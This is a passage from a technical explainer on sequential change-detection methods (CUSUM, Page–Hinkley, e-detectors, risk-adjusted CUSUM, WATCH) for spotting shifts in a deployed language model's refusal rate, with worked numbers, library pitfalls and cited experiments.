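and raises an alarm when mₙ − min(m₀, …, mₙ) exceeds H, with m₀ = 0. If a new observation takes the sum to a new minimum, the difference is zero, just as it is after a CUSUM reset. Otherwise the minimum stays where it is, and the difference changes by xₙ − μ₀ − K, exactly as U does. The two tests therefore raise the same alarms. According to Franck and colleagues, the name Page–Hinkley is common in machine learning, while the literature on quality control speaks of CUSUM.

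#### When the baseline moves with the data

In quality control, μ₀ is a target or an estimate from an initial stretch of data, and it stays fixed. Franck and colleagues found that in machine learning, μ₀ is most often the average of all observations so far, including the latest. This average starts to move towards the new level after a change.

Using the running mean as μ₀ can completely hide a slow decline in quality. Suppose the refusal rate rises steadily from 2% at launch to 3% on day 100. The running mean rises only half as far, to 2.5%, because it averages over the whole climb. The gap on day 100 is half a percentage point, which only equals the allowance K, so the sum never starts to drift upwards. If the rate then stays at 3%, the gap closes. With μ₀ fixed at 2%, the gap would exceed the allowance from day 50, and the alarm would come after about ten weeks.

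Page–Hinkley can also miss a sudden change if it comes early, because the running mean moves toward the new level. If the average shifts by Δ after ν stable observations, then m observations later the gap between the new level and the running mean is Δ × ν/(ν + m). In the running example, the rate jumps from 2% to 3% after 14,000 judged conversations. Over the next two weeks, the expected statistic rises to 27, just short of the threshold of 28, and then declines, so whether an alarm ever comes depends on chance. With a fixed baseline, the statistic would pass 28 in under six days.

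The source code of Menelaus, a Python library for drift detection, includes each new value in the running mean before subtracting the mean from that value. It also multiplies the threshold by the running mean, so a rising refusal rate raises the threshold too. A detector named CUSUM can have the same problem. The one in MOA, a widely used toolkit for data streams, also subtracts the running mean, according to the documentation for an R package from cefet-rj-dal.

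Default settings can be just as misleading. With Menelaus's default threshold of 20 and a running mean of 0.02, the effective threshold is 0.4. One refusal adds about 0.97, so the first refusal after the 30-observation burn-in would usually set off an alarm. CapyMOA's PageHinkley has a default threshold of 50 and an allowance of 0.005. Even with a fixed baseline and no forgetting, a rise from 2% to 3% would take about 10,000 conversations, or ten days, to reach that threshold.

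CapyMOA also multiplies the previous statistic by a forgetting factor of 0.9999 at each step. *Drift-Aware RL-based Wavelet Denoising for Network-Traffic Anomaly Detection* (2026) gives a version of the test with such a factor, where old evidence fades but the running mean still includes every past value. This forgetting doesn't stop the baseline from following a decline. The team in the running example should instead estimate μ₀ from a period it has checked, and keep it fixed until the team deliberately accepts a new baseline.

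### Other common detectors

The daily limit of 30 refusals is a Shewhart chart, which judges each observation or batch separately. Such charts suit large, abrupt changes. If an update made the assistant refuse every medical question, the first day's sample would contain about 109 refusals, so there would be no need to accumulate evidence over several days. Xie and colleagues cite a proof that, for a given false-alarm rate, a Shewhart chart has the best chance of catching a change at the moment it occurs.

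A sliding-window average drops older observations, while an exponentially weighted average gradually reduces their influence. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) notes that a short window reacts quickly to fast changes, but slow changes need a long one. CUSUM does not require the team to choose a window length, because its effective window reaches back to the last reset, but they must choose the size of change to detect.

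The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure uses the same log-likelihood ratios as CUSUM, but it adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible starting points of the change, whereas CUSUM uses only the largest. Its recursion is Rₙ = (1 + Rₙ₋₁) × e^ℓ(xₙ), with R₀ = 0, and a threshold of 100,000 guarantees an ARL of at least 100,000. The procedure's first-order delay is the same as CUSUM's.

ADWIN (adaptive windowing) keeps a window of recent data that grows while the average seems stable. It splits the window into an older and a newer part at many points and drops the oldest data when the two averages differ by more than chance would explain. The user doesn't have to guess the size or speed of a change. The textbook chapter *MOA's Dealing with Change* recommends ADWIN when the time scale of changes is unknown, but notes that it takes more memory and computation than CUSUM. The strict bound behind its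 guarantee also makes it slow to detect changes, and the chapter suggests that less strict tests may work better in practice.

### Where language model traffic breaks the assumptions

A proof about an idealised stream is not evidence that a method works well on real data. Zabolotnii withdrew the benchmark results in earlier versions of the paper after finding that the code had counted runs with no alarm as detections. On one public dataset, the correction lowered the detection rate from 100% to 2%. The bounds on false alarms and delay still hold, but they depend on assumptions that a language model's traffic often violates.

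A known baseline is the most fragile of these, because the refusal rate depends on what users ask. If the medical share of the traffic rises from 10% to 15%, the overall refusal rate rises to 2.5% even though the assistant's behaviour hasn't changed. W then no longer tends to fall back to zero, and the expected wait for an alarm drops from more than a century to about four weeks.

The scores are not independent either, and a cluster of related refusals, such as those from a flu wave, can push W over the threshold. MOA calls the assumption of independence "dubious, or patently false" for many streams. In *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026), applying Page's recursion to every sample of a correlated stream raised roughly ten times too many alarms, so the researchers first averaged the samples in blocks of 100. In the running example, daily totals would smooth out clusters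 that last an hour, but not a flu wave that lasts a week.

Changes to a deployed model can also be gradual or temporary, since a provider may move users to a new version over several weeks or repair a fault within days. A fault that raises the refusal rate to 3% for three days adds only about 6.6 to W on average, which is usually too little to trigger an alarm at a threshold of 11.5. W then loses this increase over the next three or four days.

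Finally, the team must choose in advance what size of change to design for, although an update might raise refusals slightly or block a whole topic. A CUSUM designed for a rise to 3% still works if the rate jumps to 4%, but its first-order delay is 1.8 days, compared with 1.5 days for one designed for 4%. If the rate rises only to 2.4%, W still drifts downwards, and an alarm can come only by chance, however long the change lasts. Lorden extended Page's method to cover all changes above a minimum size. *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM statistics* (2021) presents an algorithm that checks all sizes at once, with no minimum, and usually takes less computation than Lorden's method.

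## Detectors that do not assume a known distribution

To compute CUSUM's log-likelihood ratio, a team needs the distribution of scores before and after the change. For yes-or-no verdicts, the refusal rates before and after the change are enough. But if the judge grades each reply from 0 for a full answer to 1 for a flat refusal, with vague and partial answers in between, the team may know that the average grade is 0.10 without knowing how the grades are distributed around it. That distribution may also differ from week to week. Testing by betting can still limit false alarms in this case, using only the average.

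### A fair bet against "nothing has changed"

Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, describe the general method behind the paired test of Richter and colleagues. The gambler again starts with a wealth of 1, but now bets against the claim that nothing has changed. Before each grade arrives, the gambler chooses a stake λ. The grade X then multiplies the wealth by

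1 + λ(X − 0.10).

If the average grade is still 0.10, this multiplier averages exactly 1 however the grades are spread, so the bet is fair. If the average has risen to 0.15, a stake of 2 multiplies the wealth by 1.10 on average. Four rounds might go like this:

| Round | Stake λ | Grade X | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 2.24 |
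| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.57 |

After two good rounds, the gambler raised the stake to 3 and lost more in round 4 than with a stake of 2. Changing the stake doesn't invalidate the test. Whatever has happened so far, the next multiplier still averages 1 at any stake, as long as the gambler fixes the stake before seeing the grade. The gambler can therefore choose the stake by studying all the past data, training a neural network on them or following a hunch.

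The wealth measures the evidence for a change, because nobody can expect to get rich from fair bets. By Ville's inequality, if nothing has changed, the chance that the wealth ever reaches a is at most 1/a. To see why, suppose many gamblers each start with 1, make fair bets, and stop on reaching 20. Their average wealth stays at 1 and nobody's wealth is ever negative, so at most one gambler in 20 can reach 20.

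The argument holds only if wealth never becomes negative, which limits the stakes. In *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, Saha and Ramdas (2026) give the allowed range for a baseline mean θ as −1/(1 − θ) to 1/θ. In this example the range is about −1.1 to 10, where a negative stake is a bet that grades will fall.

The largest stake is a bad choice even when the gambler is right that the average grade has risen. If the average is now 0.15, a stake of 10 gives the highest average multiplier, 1.5, but the first grade of 0 leaves the gambler with nothing, and no later evidence can increase their wealth. Ramdas and colleagues therefore recommend choosing stakes that maximise the average logarithm of the multiplier, which determines how fast wealth grows over many rounds.

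For yes-or-no verdicts, this reduces to the likelihood ratio. With a baseline refusal rate of 2% and a stake of 0.51, a refusal multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and any other reply multiplies it by 0.99, as in the CUSUM example. If the refusal rate rises to 3%, no other bet makes the wealth grow faster.

### A new gambler at every observation

A gambler who starts betting at launch loses money until the change comes, as the gambler in the paired test does. After the two weeks without a change in the running example, the gambler would have only about one fifty-billionth of the starting wealth left.

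Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, solve this by starting a new gambler, with a wealth of 1, at every observation. Each gambler's wealth is an e-process, meaning that its expected value at any stopping time is at most 1 if nothing has changed. The monitor adds up the wealth of all gamblers. With the grades and stakes from the first table, the total develops as follows:

| Round | Multiplier | Gambler 1 | Gambler 2 | Gambler 3 | Gambler 4 | Total |
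|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.80 | | | | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.12 | 1.40 | | | 2.52 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.24 | 2.80 | 2.00 | | 7.04 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 1.57 | 1.96 | 1.40 | 0.70 | 5.63 |

Gambler 2 is now the richest, having missed the loss in round 1. If all gamblers use the same stake in each round, the monitor doesn't need to track them separately. It adds 1 to the previous total for the new gambler and applies the multiplier Lₙ:

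Mₙ = (1 + Mₙ₋₁) × Lₙ, with M₀ = 0.

In round 4, for example, the total is (1 + 7.04) × 0.7 = 5.63. This update rule is the Shiryaev–Roberts recursion with a bet in place of the likelihood ratio.

Each observation brings one unit of new money into the game, and no gambler can expect to make a profit while nothing has changed. At any stopping time τ, the total is therefore on average no larger than the number of observations:

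E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ].

Any non-negative process with this property is an e-detector. Suppose the team raises an alarm at the first time N when M reaches 1/α. The total at the alarm is at least 1/α, so

1/α ≤ E[M_N] ≤ E[N] = ARL.

If the alarm has some chance of never sounding, the ARL is infinite, so the guarantee still holds. To get an ARL of at least 100 days, the team sets the threshold to 100,000, without simulating the traffic or assuming a formula for how the grades are distributed.

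An e-detector also limits the chance of an early false alarm, which a bound on the ARL alone does not. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) gives the example of a rule with an ARL of 4 that raises a false alarm at the first observation half the time and at the seventh otherwise. With an e-detector and a threshold of b, the chance of a false alarm within the first t observations is at most t/b. In the running example, that is at most 1% for the first day and 7% for the first week.

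#### The sum or the maximum

The CUSUM version of the e-detector uses the richest gambler's wealth instead of the total, which the Shiryaev–Roberts version uses. The total is at least as large, so at the same threshold the Shiryaev–Roberts version never raises its alarm later than the CUSUM version. Shin and colleagues recommend the Shiryaev–Roberts version for this reason.

In the running example, CUSUM with a threshold of 100,000 has a true ARL of more than a century and takes about five days to detect a rise in refusals from 2% to 3%. For the Shiryaev–Roberts version with exactly fair bets at the same threshold, the ARL equals the average total at the alarm. The last multiplier is at most 1.5, so that total can't be much above 150,000, and the ARL is between 100 and 150 days. By a rough calculation, the delay is about two days. A team could make CUSUM just as fast by lowering its threshold,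 but it doesn't know the distribution it would need to work out how far.

#### Changes of unknown size

The best stake depends on the size of the change, which the team doesn't know either. It can run several e-detectors with different stakes and average them, because an average of e-detectors is itself an e-detector. If it runs four, tuned to refusal rates of 2.5%, 3%, 4% and 6%, their average reaches 100,000 no later than when the best of them reaches 400,000. If the rate rises to 3%, this takes at most a little over 600 extra conversations. The team can't use the maximum of the e-detectors instead of the average, because the maximum generally loses the guarantee.

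#### A baseline that moves a little

The pre-change data don't have to be independent or identically distributed. With positive stakes, the detector only requires that the expected next grade, given everything so far, never exceeds 0.10. Shin and colleagues illustrate this with the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team, whose point differences varied between seasons in a way that was hard to model. They assumed only that no game would end with a difference of more than 80 points and that the average before any improvement was at most −1. With a threshold of 1,000 games, more than ten regular seasons, the detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

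A language model team could use this freedom to treat any average grade up to 0.12 as normal, so that small shifts in traffic would not break the guarantee. But as long as the true average is 0.10, the bets lose money, so real changes take longer to detect. A lasting rise to 0.12 would also not count as a change.

#### What it costs to know only the average

E-detectors need not be conservative, despite their reputation. In *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, Ram and Ramdas (2026) consider all detectors that guarantee an ARL for every baseline with a mean below some limit. They prove that the delay of such a detector can't fall much below ln(ARL) divided by the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new distribution and any allowed baseline. They also construct a betting-based detector for bounded scores that reaches this bound as the ARL grows.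 For refusals, the closest allowed baseline is a 2% refusal rate, so to first order the detector is as fast as one designed for a known 2% baseline.

For graded scores, detection speed depends on how widely the grades vary. Saha and Ramdas simulated a rise in the mean from 0.3 to 0.5, with a gambler who started betting exactly at the change and spread the wealth over many stakes. With yes-or-no scores, the gambler needed a median of 153 observations to reach a wealth of 100,000. With scores clustered closely around 0.5, the median was 28, even though the gambler did not know in advance how much the scores varied. This is a reason to prefer a judge that gives consistent grades over one that gives only yes-or-no verdicts.

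### When the team has to estimate the baseline

The bets described so far assume that the gambler knows the baseline average exactly. In practice, a team has to estimate it, and if the estimate is too low, every bet becomes slightly profitable even when nothing has changed. Zhou and colleagues address this with an asymptotic e-detector, which replaces the unknown average with an estimate from a calibration set of m observations collected before monitoring begins.

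Their gambler also chooses what to measure. In each round, it proposes a witness function f, a way of scoring observations that it expects to give higher values after the change. The return is the new observation's score minus the average score of the calibration set Z₁, …, Zₘ:

r = f(X) − (f(Z₁) + … + f(Zₘ))/m.

The total then follows the same recursion as before, with 1 + λr as the multiplier. The proof that the ARL is at least 1/α in the limit of large m relies on four conditions:

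- The gambler chooses each witness function using only past observations from the stream, never the calibration set or the returns computed from it. The function's values must lie between −B and B, and the stake can be at most 1/(2B).
- The witness functions come from a family simple enough that a large calibration set gives accurate averages for all of them at once.
- The calibration set is a random sample from the pre-change distribution and is independent of the stream.
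- The false-alarm times satisfy a technical condition that prevents extremely long waits from dominating their average.

Keeping the calibration set out of the classifier's training data prevents a form of overfitting. A classifier trained on those observations could learn to give them low scores. New observations would then score higher by comparison, and the gambler would make money even though nothing had changed.

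#### How large the calibration set must be

The theorem doesn't specify how large m must be, so Zhou and colleagues simulated 2,000 streams without a change for each setting. The measured ARL was above its target except with a calibration set of 10 and the largest target, 10,000 observations. They chose m = 30 for their experiments.

The ARL was far above target when the score was fixed and much closer when the gambler kept learning a new one. But a high ARL can hide early false alarms, because a few streams with extremely late alarms can offset many with early ones. If a calibration set happens to have too high an average, the bets lose money and the next alarm may come extremely late. At a threshold of 300, alarm times with m = 30 were distributed similarly to those with an exactly known baseline, which is reassuring for scores like those in the simulations.

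A baseline estimated from calibration data is unreliable for rare events. At a refusal rate of 2%, a calibration set of 30 conversations has a 55% chance of containing no refusals, which makes the estimated baseline zero. With a stake of 0.5, each refusal then multiplies the total by 1.5 and no reply reduces it, so the total passes 100,000 after about 17 refusals, usually before the end of the first day. Even with 20,000 calibration conversations, the estimate is typically off by about 0.1 percentage points, and an estimate of 1.9% instead of 2% roughly halves the ARL. A team that counts rare refusals therefore needs either weeks of calibration data or a baseline set above its estimate.

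#### Betting against every possible baseline

Saha and Ramdas avoid the estimate. For every candidate baseline, they compute the total wealth of gamblers betting against it, and they raise an alarm only when the smallest total reaches the threshold. The true baseline is among the candidates, so the smallest total can't exceed the total for the true baseline. The ARL guarantee therefore holds exactly, without a calibration set.

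The detector needs enough data from before the change, because otherwise the new distribution alone can fit nearly all the data. In a simulation with 500 normally distributed observations before the change and a threshold of 1,000, it took an average of 17.3 observations to detect a shift of one standard deviation. The theoretical first-order delay was 13.8, and an earlier method based on repeated confidence intervals took 28.5.

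The exact version also has to update a gambler for every past starting time, so the work per observation keeps growing. After a month, the team in the running example would be updating 30,000 gamblers for each new conversation. The method can handle some dependence between scores, though. Saha and Ramdas give a version for yes-or-no scores in which the chance of a "yes" depends on the previous score, as it might when one refusal makes another more likely.

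### Experiments with text, images and clinical notes

Zhou and colleagues tested several ways of choosing the witness function. Each method estimates when the change happened, trains a simple classifier to separate the observations before and after that point, and bets that the next observation will look like the later group. The methods differ in the classifier's input.

The embedding bettor uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the content of a text or image. The concept bettor uses gpt-4.1-mini, a language model, to summarise past observations in key phrases. It groups the phrases into topics, selects those whose frequency has changed most, and uses the language model to turn them into yes-or-no questions. The answers are the classifier's input. A third bettor uses a small set of features extracted from the embeddings by a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that describes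 each input with only a few active features. The ensemble averages the e-detectors of the embedding and concept bettors.

| Data | Change | Fastest | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Share mentioning ambiance rises from 0.52 to 0.88 | Concepts | Ensemble |
| Bird photographs | Share with yellow bills rises from 0.17 to 0.64 | Ensemble | Concepts |
| Bird photographs | Share with white crowns rises from 0.30 to 0.95 | Ensemble | Concepts |
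| Clinical notes from an AI scribe | Vendor updates the model | Ensemble and embeddings | Concepts and sparse features |

On the restaurant reviews, the concept bettor soon arrived at questions such as whether the review mentions the restaurant's atmosphere. It was only slightly slower than a detector given the true difference between the two groups of reviews. A monitor whose fixed score came from a written description of the ambiance shift was much slower, even though its designers knew what would change. The embedding of a sentence about ambiance apparently didn't point in the same direction as the actual shift.

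The clinical notes came from the rheumatology department at the University of California, San Francisco, where an AI scribe drafts notes that clinicians correct. Each observation was the set of edits between a draft and the signed note. The researchers built streams from notes written in the 60 days before and after a known model update in February 2026. All the adaptive bettors detected the update much faster than the fixed monitors. Embeddings did better than concepts here, probably because the update changed the whole structure of the drafts rather than a single nameable feature.

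The concepts were still useful for explaining the alarm. Questions about unnecessary content in the drafts, or about edits removing it, applied to an average of 79% of notes before the update and 60% afterwards. The drop matched the rheumatologists' reports that the new drafts were better structured and less padded. The hospital's AI operations team found the concept bettor more useful because its questions suggested what to improve.

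These results are encouraging but come from short streams, with 50 to 100 observations before the change and 150 to 300 after it. The researchers ran the concept bettor and the ensemble only 30 times per setting and didn't test them on streams without a change. They argue that the false-alarm results for the other bettors carry over, because the language model affects only which features the classifier receives. The scribe experiment covers only one update, whose date was known. The median cost of running the language model was $2.26 for a stream of restaurant reviews and $13.59 for a stream of clinical notes. At the rate for clinical notes, monitoring 1,000 conversations a day would cost more than $50 a day.

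### Why a shift in traffic still counts as a change

The asymptotic e-detector assumes that observations before the change are independent and come from one stable distribution, and that the language model answering the yes-or-no questions does not change. User traffic is rarely that stable, and a bettor that tests for any difference will often detect a harmless change before a harmful one.

When the medical share of the traffic doubles from 10% to 20%, a CUSUM that monitors refusals needs about 5,200 scored conversations to detect the change. A bettor that reads the conversations can bet directly on whether they are about medicine, so each one provides about 20 times as much evidence. By the same first-order formula, the bettor raises an alarm after about 260 conversations, or six hours, once it has learned to bet on this topic. The alarm is statistically correct because the stream's distribution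 has changed, but the assistant is behaving exactly as before.

The team can at least see what the concept bettor was betting on, and a question such as "Does the user describe symptoms?" would direct their attention to the traffic. They can also instruct the language model to extract key phrases only from the assistant's replies, but this only partly helps, because the replies also change when more users ask medical questions.

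## Correcting for shifts in the traffic

When medical questions rise from 10% to 20% of the traffic, the overall refusal rate rises from 2% to 3% even though the assistant hasn't changed. A plain CUSUM raises an alarm after about five days, as it would after a faulty update. To avoid this alarm, the team has to compare refusals with the number it should expect from the questions users ask now.

### Separate monitors and a fixed mix

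The simplest remedy is to split the traffic into strata, here general and medical questions, and give each its own baseline and CUSUM. When the medical share doubles, the medical monitor receives 200 conversations a day instead of 100, but the refusal rate for medical questions stays at 11%. However, each monitor uses only part of the evidence. With 50 topics, a typical monitor would receive 20 conversations a day, and a small change across all topics could take months to trigger any of them.

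Running several monitors doesn't weaken the guarantee on false alarms. If each uses a threshold of 11.5, the average wait for the first false alarm from any of them is still at least 100,000 conversations. This is because each conversation enters only one monitor, so in betting terms it still brings only one unit of new money into the game.

The team can also keep a single monitor and reweight the conversations to the old mix. After the medical share doubles from 10% to 20%, each medical conversation counts as 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 and each general one as 0.9/0.8 = 1.125. The day's 22 medical refusals then count as 11 and the 8 general ones as 9, for a total of 20, the same as before the shift.

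Reweighting works badly when a topic nearly disappears. If medical questions fell to 1% of the traffic, each of the ten in the sample would count tenfold, and the typical noise in the daily figure would rise from about 4 to about 10. A topic missing from the old mix, such as requests for a new image tool, has no weight. The reweighted rate also stays at 2% while 3% of users get a refusal, so the team should watch the raw rate too.

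### Adjusting for the risk of each question

Hospitals have the same problem with surgeons. One who takes the sickest patients will lose more of them than a trainee who gets the easy cases, even if both operate equally well. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, therefore made each CUSUM increment depend on the patient's risk before the operation:

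W = y ln R − ln(1 − p + Rp).

For the assistant, y is 1 if it refuses a question and 0 otherwise, and p is the refusal probability the team expects for that question. The odds of a refusal are p/(1 − p), and the team wants to detect a rise in these odds by a factor of R. W is the log-likelihood ratio between the raised odds and the expected ones. The team keeps a running sum of W and resets it to zero whenever it would fall below zero.

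The table below gives the increments for R = 1.5. Its last two columns show the average increment before and after an update that multiplies the odds of refusal by 1.5, which raises the overall refusal rate from 2% to 2.9%.

| Stratum | Refusal | Other reply | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General (p = 0.01) | 0.4005 | −0.0050 | −0.0009 | 0.0011 |
| Medical (p = 0.11) | 0.3519 | −0.0535 | −0.0089 | 0.0099 |

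An answered medical question subtracts ten times as much as an answered general one, because the assistant was more likely to refuse it. Before the update, the average increment is negative for both kinds of question, so it is negative for any mix of the two. The sum falls by an average of 1.7 a day when 10% of questions are medical and by 2.5 a day when 20% are. The same holds for any number of strata. Each stratum's average increment, p ln R − ln(1 − p + Rp), is below zero for every p between 0 and 1, because the logarithm of an average is larger than the average of the logarithms.

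The correction also keeps the guarantee that the ARL is at least e^h under any mix of questions, provided the values of p are right. Before a change, e^W averages (1 − p + Rp)/(1 − p + Rp) = 1 for every question, so each attempt to reach the threshold still succeeds with a probability of at most e^−h.

The next table gives first-order delays in days for three designs with a threshold of 11.5. In the last row, medical questions get harder. Suppose the assistant refuses 35% of questions about drug doses and 5% of other medical questions, and dose questions grow from a fifth of medical traffic to a half. The assistant then refuses 20% of medical questions, even though its behaviour hasn't changed.

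| What happens | Plain CUSUM | Risk-adjusted CUSUM | Medical monitor alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical share doubles | 5.2 | No upward drift | No upward drift |
| Update raises medical refusals to 21% | 5.2 | 5.0 | 3.6 |
| Update multiplies all odds by 1.5 | 6.3 | 5.9 | 11.6 |
| Medical questions get harder | 6.4 | 6.0 | 4.2 |

Risk adjustment removes the alarm caused by the doubled medical share without slowing detection of the real changes. The separate medical monitor is faster than the risk-adjusted one when only medical answers change, but about half as fast when all answers change, so a team has reason to run both.

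Neither separates the effect of harder questions from the effect of a worse model. The team could put dose questions in their own stratum, but only after someone has noticed them. Paired replies avoid this problem because the reference model receives the same harder questions.

#### What happened with surgeons

Steiner and colleagues tried the method on 6,994 heart operations at one British centre between 1992 and 1998. They used the first two years to estimate how the risk of death within 30 days depends on the Parsonnet score, which combines factors such as age, diabetes and kidney function. The estimated risk ranged from 2.5% for the lowest score to 86% for the highest.

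An unadjusted CUSUM signalled that the trainee surgeons were doing better than their peers and that one experienced surgeon was doing worse. Both signals disappeared after risk adjustment. The trainees had operated on easier cases, and a senior surgeon took over when an operation went badly. Steiner and colleagues repeated the analysis with 1,000 resampled versions of the early data to check whether errors in the risk estimates had produced this result. The finding for the trainees held up well, but the finding for the experienced surgeon was less certain.

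They also compared their increments with simply adding up observed minus expected deaths. With the same ARL, detecting a doubling of the odds took an average of 215 patients with the likelihood-based increments and 485 with the simple difference. The simple difference also has the right average under any mix, but it doesn't weight each outcome by how much evidence it gives.

The actual ARL still depends on the mix, although the guaranteed minimum doesn't. Wittenberg (2022), in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, set a threshold that gave an ARL of 7,500 patients and then varied the patient mix. The ARL fell to 4,342 with an artificial high-risk mix and rose to about 12,400 with a low-risk one. The guaranteed minimum at that threshold is only about 94, so a hospital that relies on the calculated 7,500 has to recalculate it when its patients change. Changes are also detected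 after fewer patients in a high-risk mix, because high-risk patients' outcomes carry more information. With thresholds reset to give every mix an ARL of 7,500, detecting a doubling of the odds took 142 high-risk patients, compared with 296 low-risk ones.

#### Choosing the risk factors

*SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (Gomon, Fiocco and colleagues, 2023) suggests using logistic regression to estimate p for each patient, and a language model team can do the same for each prompt. Topic, language and time of day are natural inputs, as is the length of the conversation so far, since quality can decline in long conversations.

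The inputs should describe what users bring to the assistant and leave out anything the assistant affects. The Parsonnet score omits the technical difficulty of a patient's coronary arteries for a similar reason. Surgeons judge this difficulty themselves, and Steiner and colleagues warn that surgeons could use it to raise the predicted risk until their results always looked better than expected. If a team assigned topics by reading the assistant's replies, an update that made the assistant treat ordinary questions as medical would raise both p and refusals, hiding the fault. The user's later messages can cause the same problem, because a refusal changes what the user asks next.

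### Alarms for harmful shifts only

A team can define harm and ignore every shift that causes no harm, instead of listing the shifts it wants to ignore. Most methods of this kind come from ordinary machine learning, where a model predicts a label and its error is known once the true label arrives. For the assistant, an error could be an unjustified refusal, and the label would be a person's judgement of the reply.

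Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, test the null hypothesis that the average error since launch has never exceeded the baseline error by more than a tolerance. They use labelled data to calculate an upper confidence limit for the baseline error. They track the live error with a confidence sequence, which is a confidence interval that stays valid when updated after every observation. The alarm goes off when the lower limit for the live error exceeds the upper limit for the baseline error by more than the tolerance.

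The test's chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ, a level the team chooses. This limit holds even if the live data keep drifting, as long as the errors are bounded and the observations are independent. The test needs true labels for the live data, but they can arrive late. In an experiment with an image classifier and three densities of artificial fog, only the densest fog consistently set off the alarm.

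If the assistant's medical traffic doubles and the tolerance is half a percentage point, the test should eventually raise an alarm, because users now get more refusals. This test checks whether users are worse off, whatever the cause, so it can't replace a test of whether the model has changed.

Like other tests that pool all data since launch, the basic version is slow to detect late changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore also describe a version that starts a new test at every observation, much as e-detectors do, and raises an alarm when any of these tests rejects. The ARL is then at least 1/δ.

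#### Predicting errors without live labels

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces the live labels with a second model that predicts errors from the inputs. The null hypothesis is that the average share of large errors since launch exceeds the baseline share by at most a set tolerance. The method needs labelled data only before deployment, to train the second model and choose a cutoff above which it flags an input. The cutoff must keep false discoveries, which are flagged inputs whose error was small, to at most a fifth of the flagged calibration inputs. The monitor then tracks the flagged share and subtracts the share of false discoveries found in calibration.

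The method can work even when the second model predicts errors poorly. In experiments on four datasets with artificial shifts, the model explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in errors, yet the method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors instead detected 67% of the harmful shifts, and 41% of the alarms were false. On census data from different states and years, the method missed more than half of the harmful shifts but raised few false alarms.

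The guarantee requires that false discoveries are on average no more common in live data than in calibration. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations, but if medical traffic doubled, the monitor could flag twice as many medical questions that the assistant answers. Refusals may also be too hard to predict. A model that uses only the topic can't meet the limit on false discoveries, because the assistant answers 89% of medical questions.

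The more serious problem for a team that wants to catch faulty updates is that the second model uses only the inputs. If an update makes the assistant refuse more of the same questions, the flagged share stays the same and the method raises no alarm. It can detect that users have moved towards questions the assistant handles badly, but not that the assistant now handles the same questions worse.

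#### A change in the mix of classes

Sometimes a team wants an alarm for the shift in traffic itself. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (Evans and G'Sell, 2021) gives the example of a dengue outbreak, in which more patients have the disease but its symptoms stay the same. This is label shift, where the shares of the classes change but the cases within each class look the same as before. The null hypothesis is that the shares have not changed.

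The method needs labelled training data but no labels for the live stream. If a classifier gives an observation the probability a of belonging to a class whose share rises from π to π′, the likelihood ratio is

a × π′/π + (1 − a) × (1 − π′)/(1 − π).

The team can feed this ratio into CUSUM or the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure. If the team doesn't know the new share, it averages over several possible values. Evans and G'Sell prove that the detector's delay approaches the best possible as the classifier's probabilities approach the true ones.

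With a topic classifier, an obviously medical question has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.1 = 2 and an obviously general one has a ratio of 0.8/0.9 = 0.89. The detector would raise an alarm for the doubled medical share after about six hours, as fast as the bettor that reads the conversations. This alarm is not evidence of harm, but it would explain a rise in the raw refusal rate several days before plain CUSUM detected it. The classifier could also detect attempts to obtain dangerous instructions, whose share of the traffic may jump when a new trick spreads. But if the trick makes these requests look different from earlier ones, the label-shift assumption fails.

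#### Reweighting the past to match new prompts

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) combines reweighting with betting. The method scores how strange each labelled observation is, for example by the size of the prediction error. It then ranks the new score among those of a calibration set, which produces a conformal p-value between 0 and 1. If nothing has changed, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. A gambler bets against this, and the gambler's wealth, called a conformal martingale, grows when strange observations become too common or too rare.

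A plain conformal martingale would also react to the doubled share of medical conversations. WATCH therefore trains a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones and uses it to reweight the calibration set. In the running example, old medical conversations would get a weight of 2 and old general ones a weight of 0.89. The reweighted calibration set would then have a 3% refusal rate, matching the live stream, so the martingale would have no tendency to grow.

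The null hypothesis is that the distribution of labels for a given input hasn't changed and that the estimated weights are correct. The method needs labels for both the calibration set and the live data. The false-alarm guarantees are the same as for other betting tests, so a Shiryaev–Roberts version with threshold c has an ARL of at least c.

A second martingale watches only the inputs. It tells WATCH when to start reweighting and helps to explain alarms:

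| Martingale on inputs | Weighted martingale | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Quiet | Mild traffic shift, corrected by reweighting |
| Alarm | Alarm | Traffic shift too extreme to correct |
| Quiet | Alarm | Changed relation between inputs and labels |

The second row can mislead. If an update goes out in the week that medical traffic doubles, both martingales may raise alarms, and a reader using the table would attribute them to the traffic.

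On three tabular datasets in which the relation between inputs and labels changed, WATCH took an average of 116 to 190 observations to raise an alarm. A test by Podkopaev and Ramdas with the same limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm took 537 to 803. The difference was much smaller when Prinster and colleagues compared versions with an ARL of 20,000. WATCH took 102, 156 and 143 observations on the three datasets, and the version by Podkopaev and Ramdas that updates after every observation took 111, 154 and 193. The comparison is also slightly unfair, because WATCH can detect any change in the scores, including an improvement, while the other test detects only an increase in errors.

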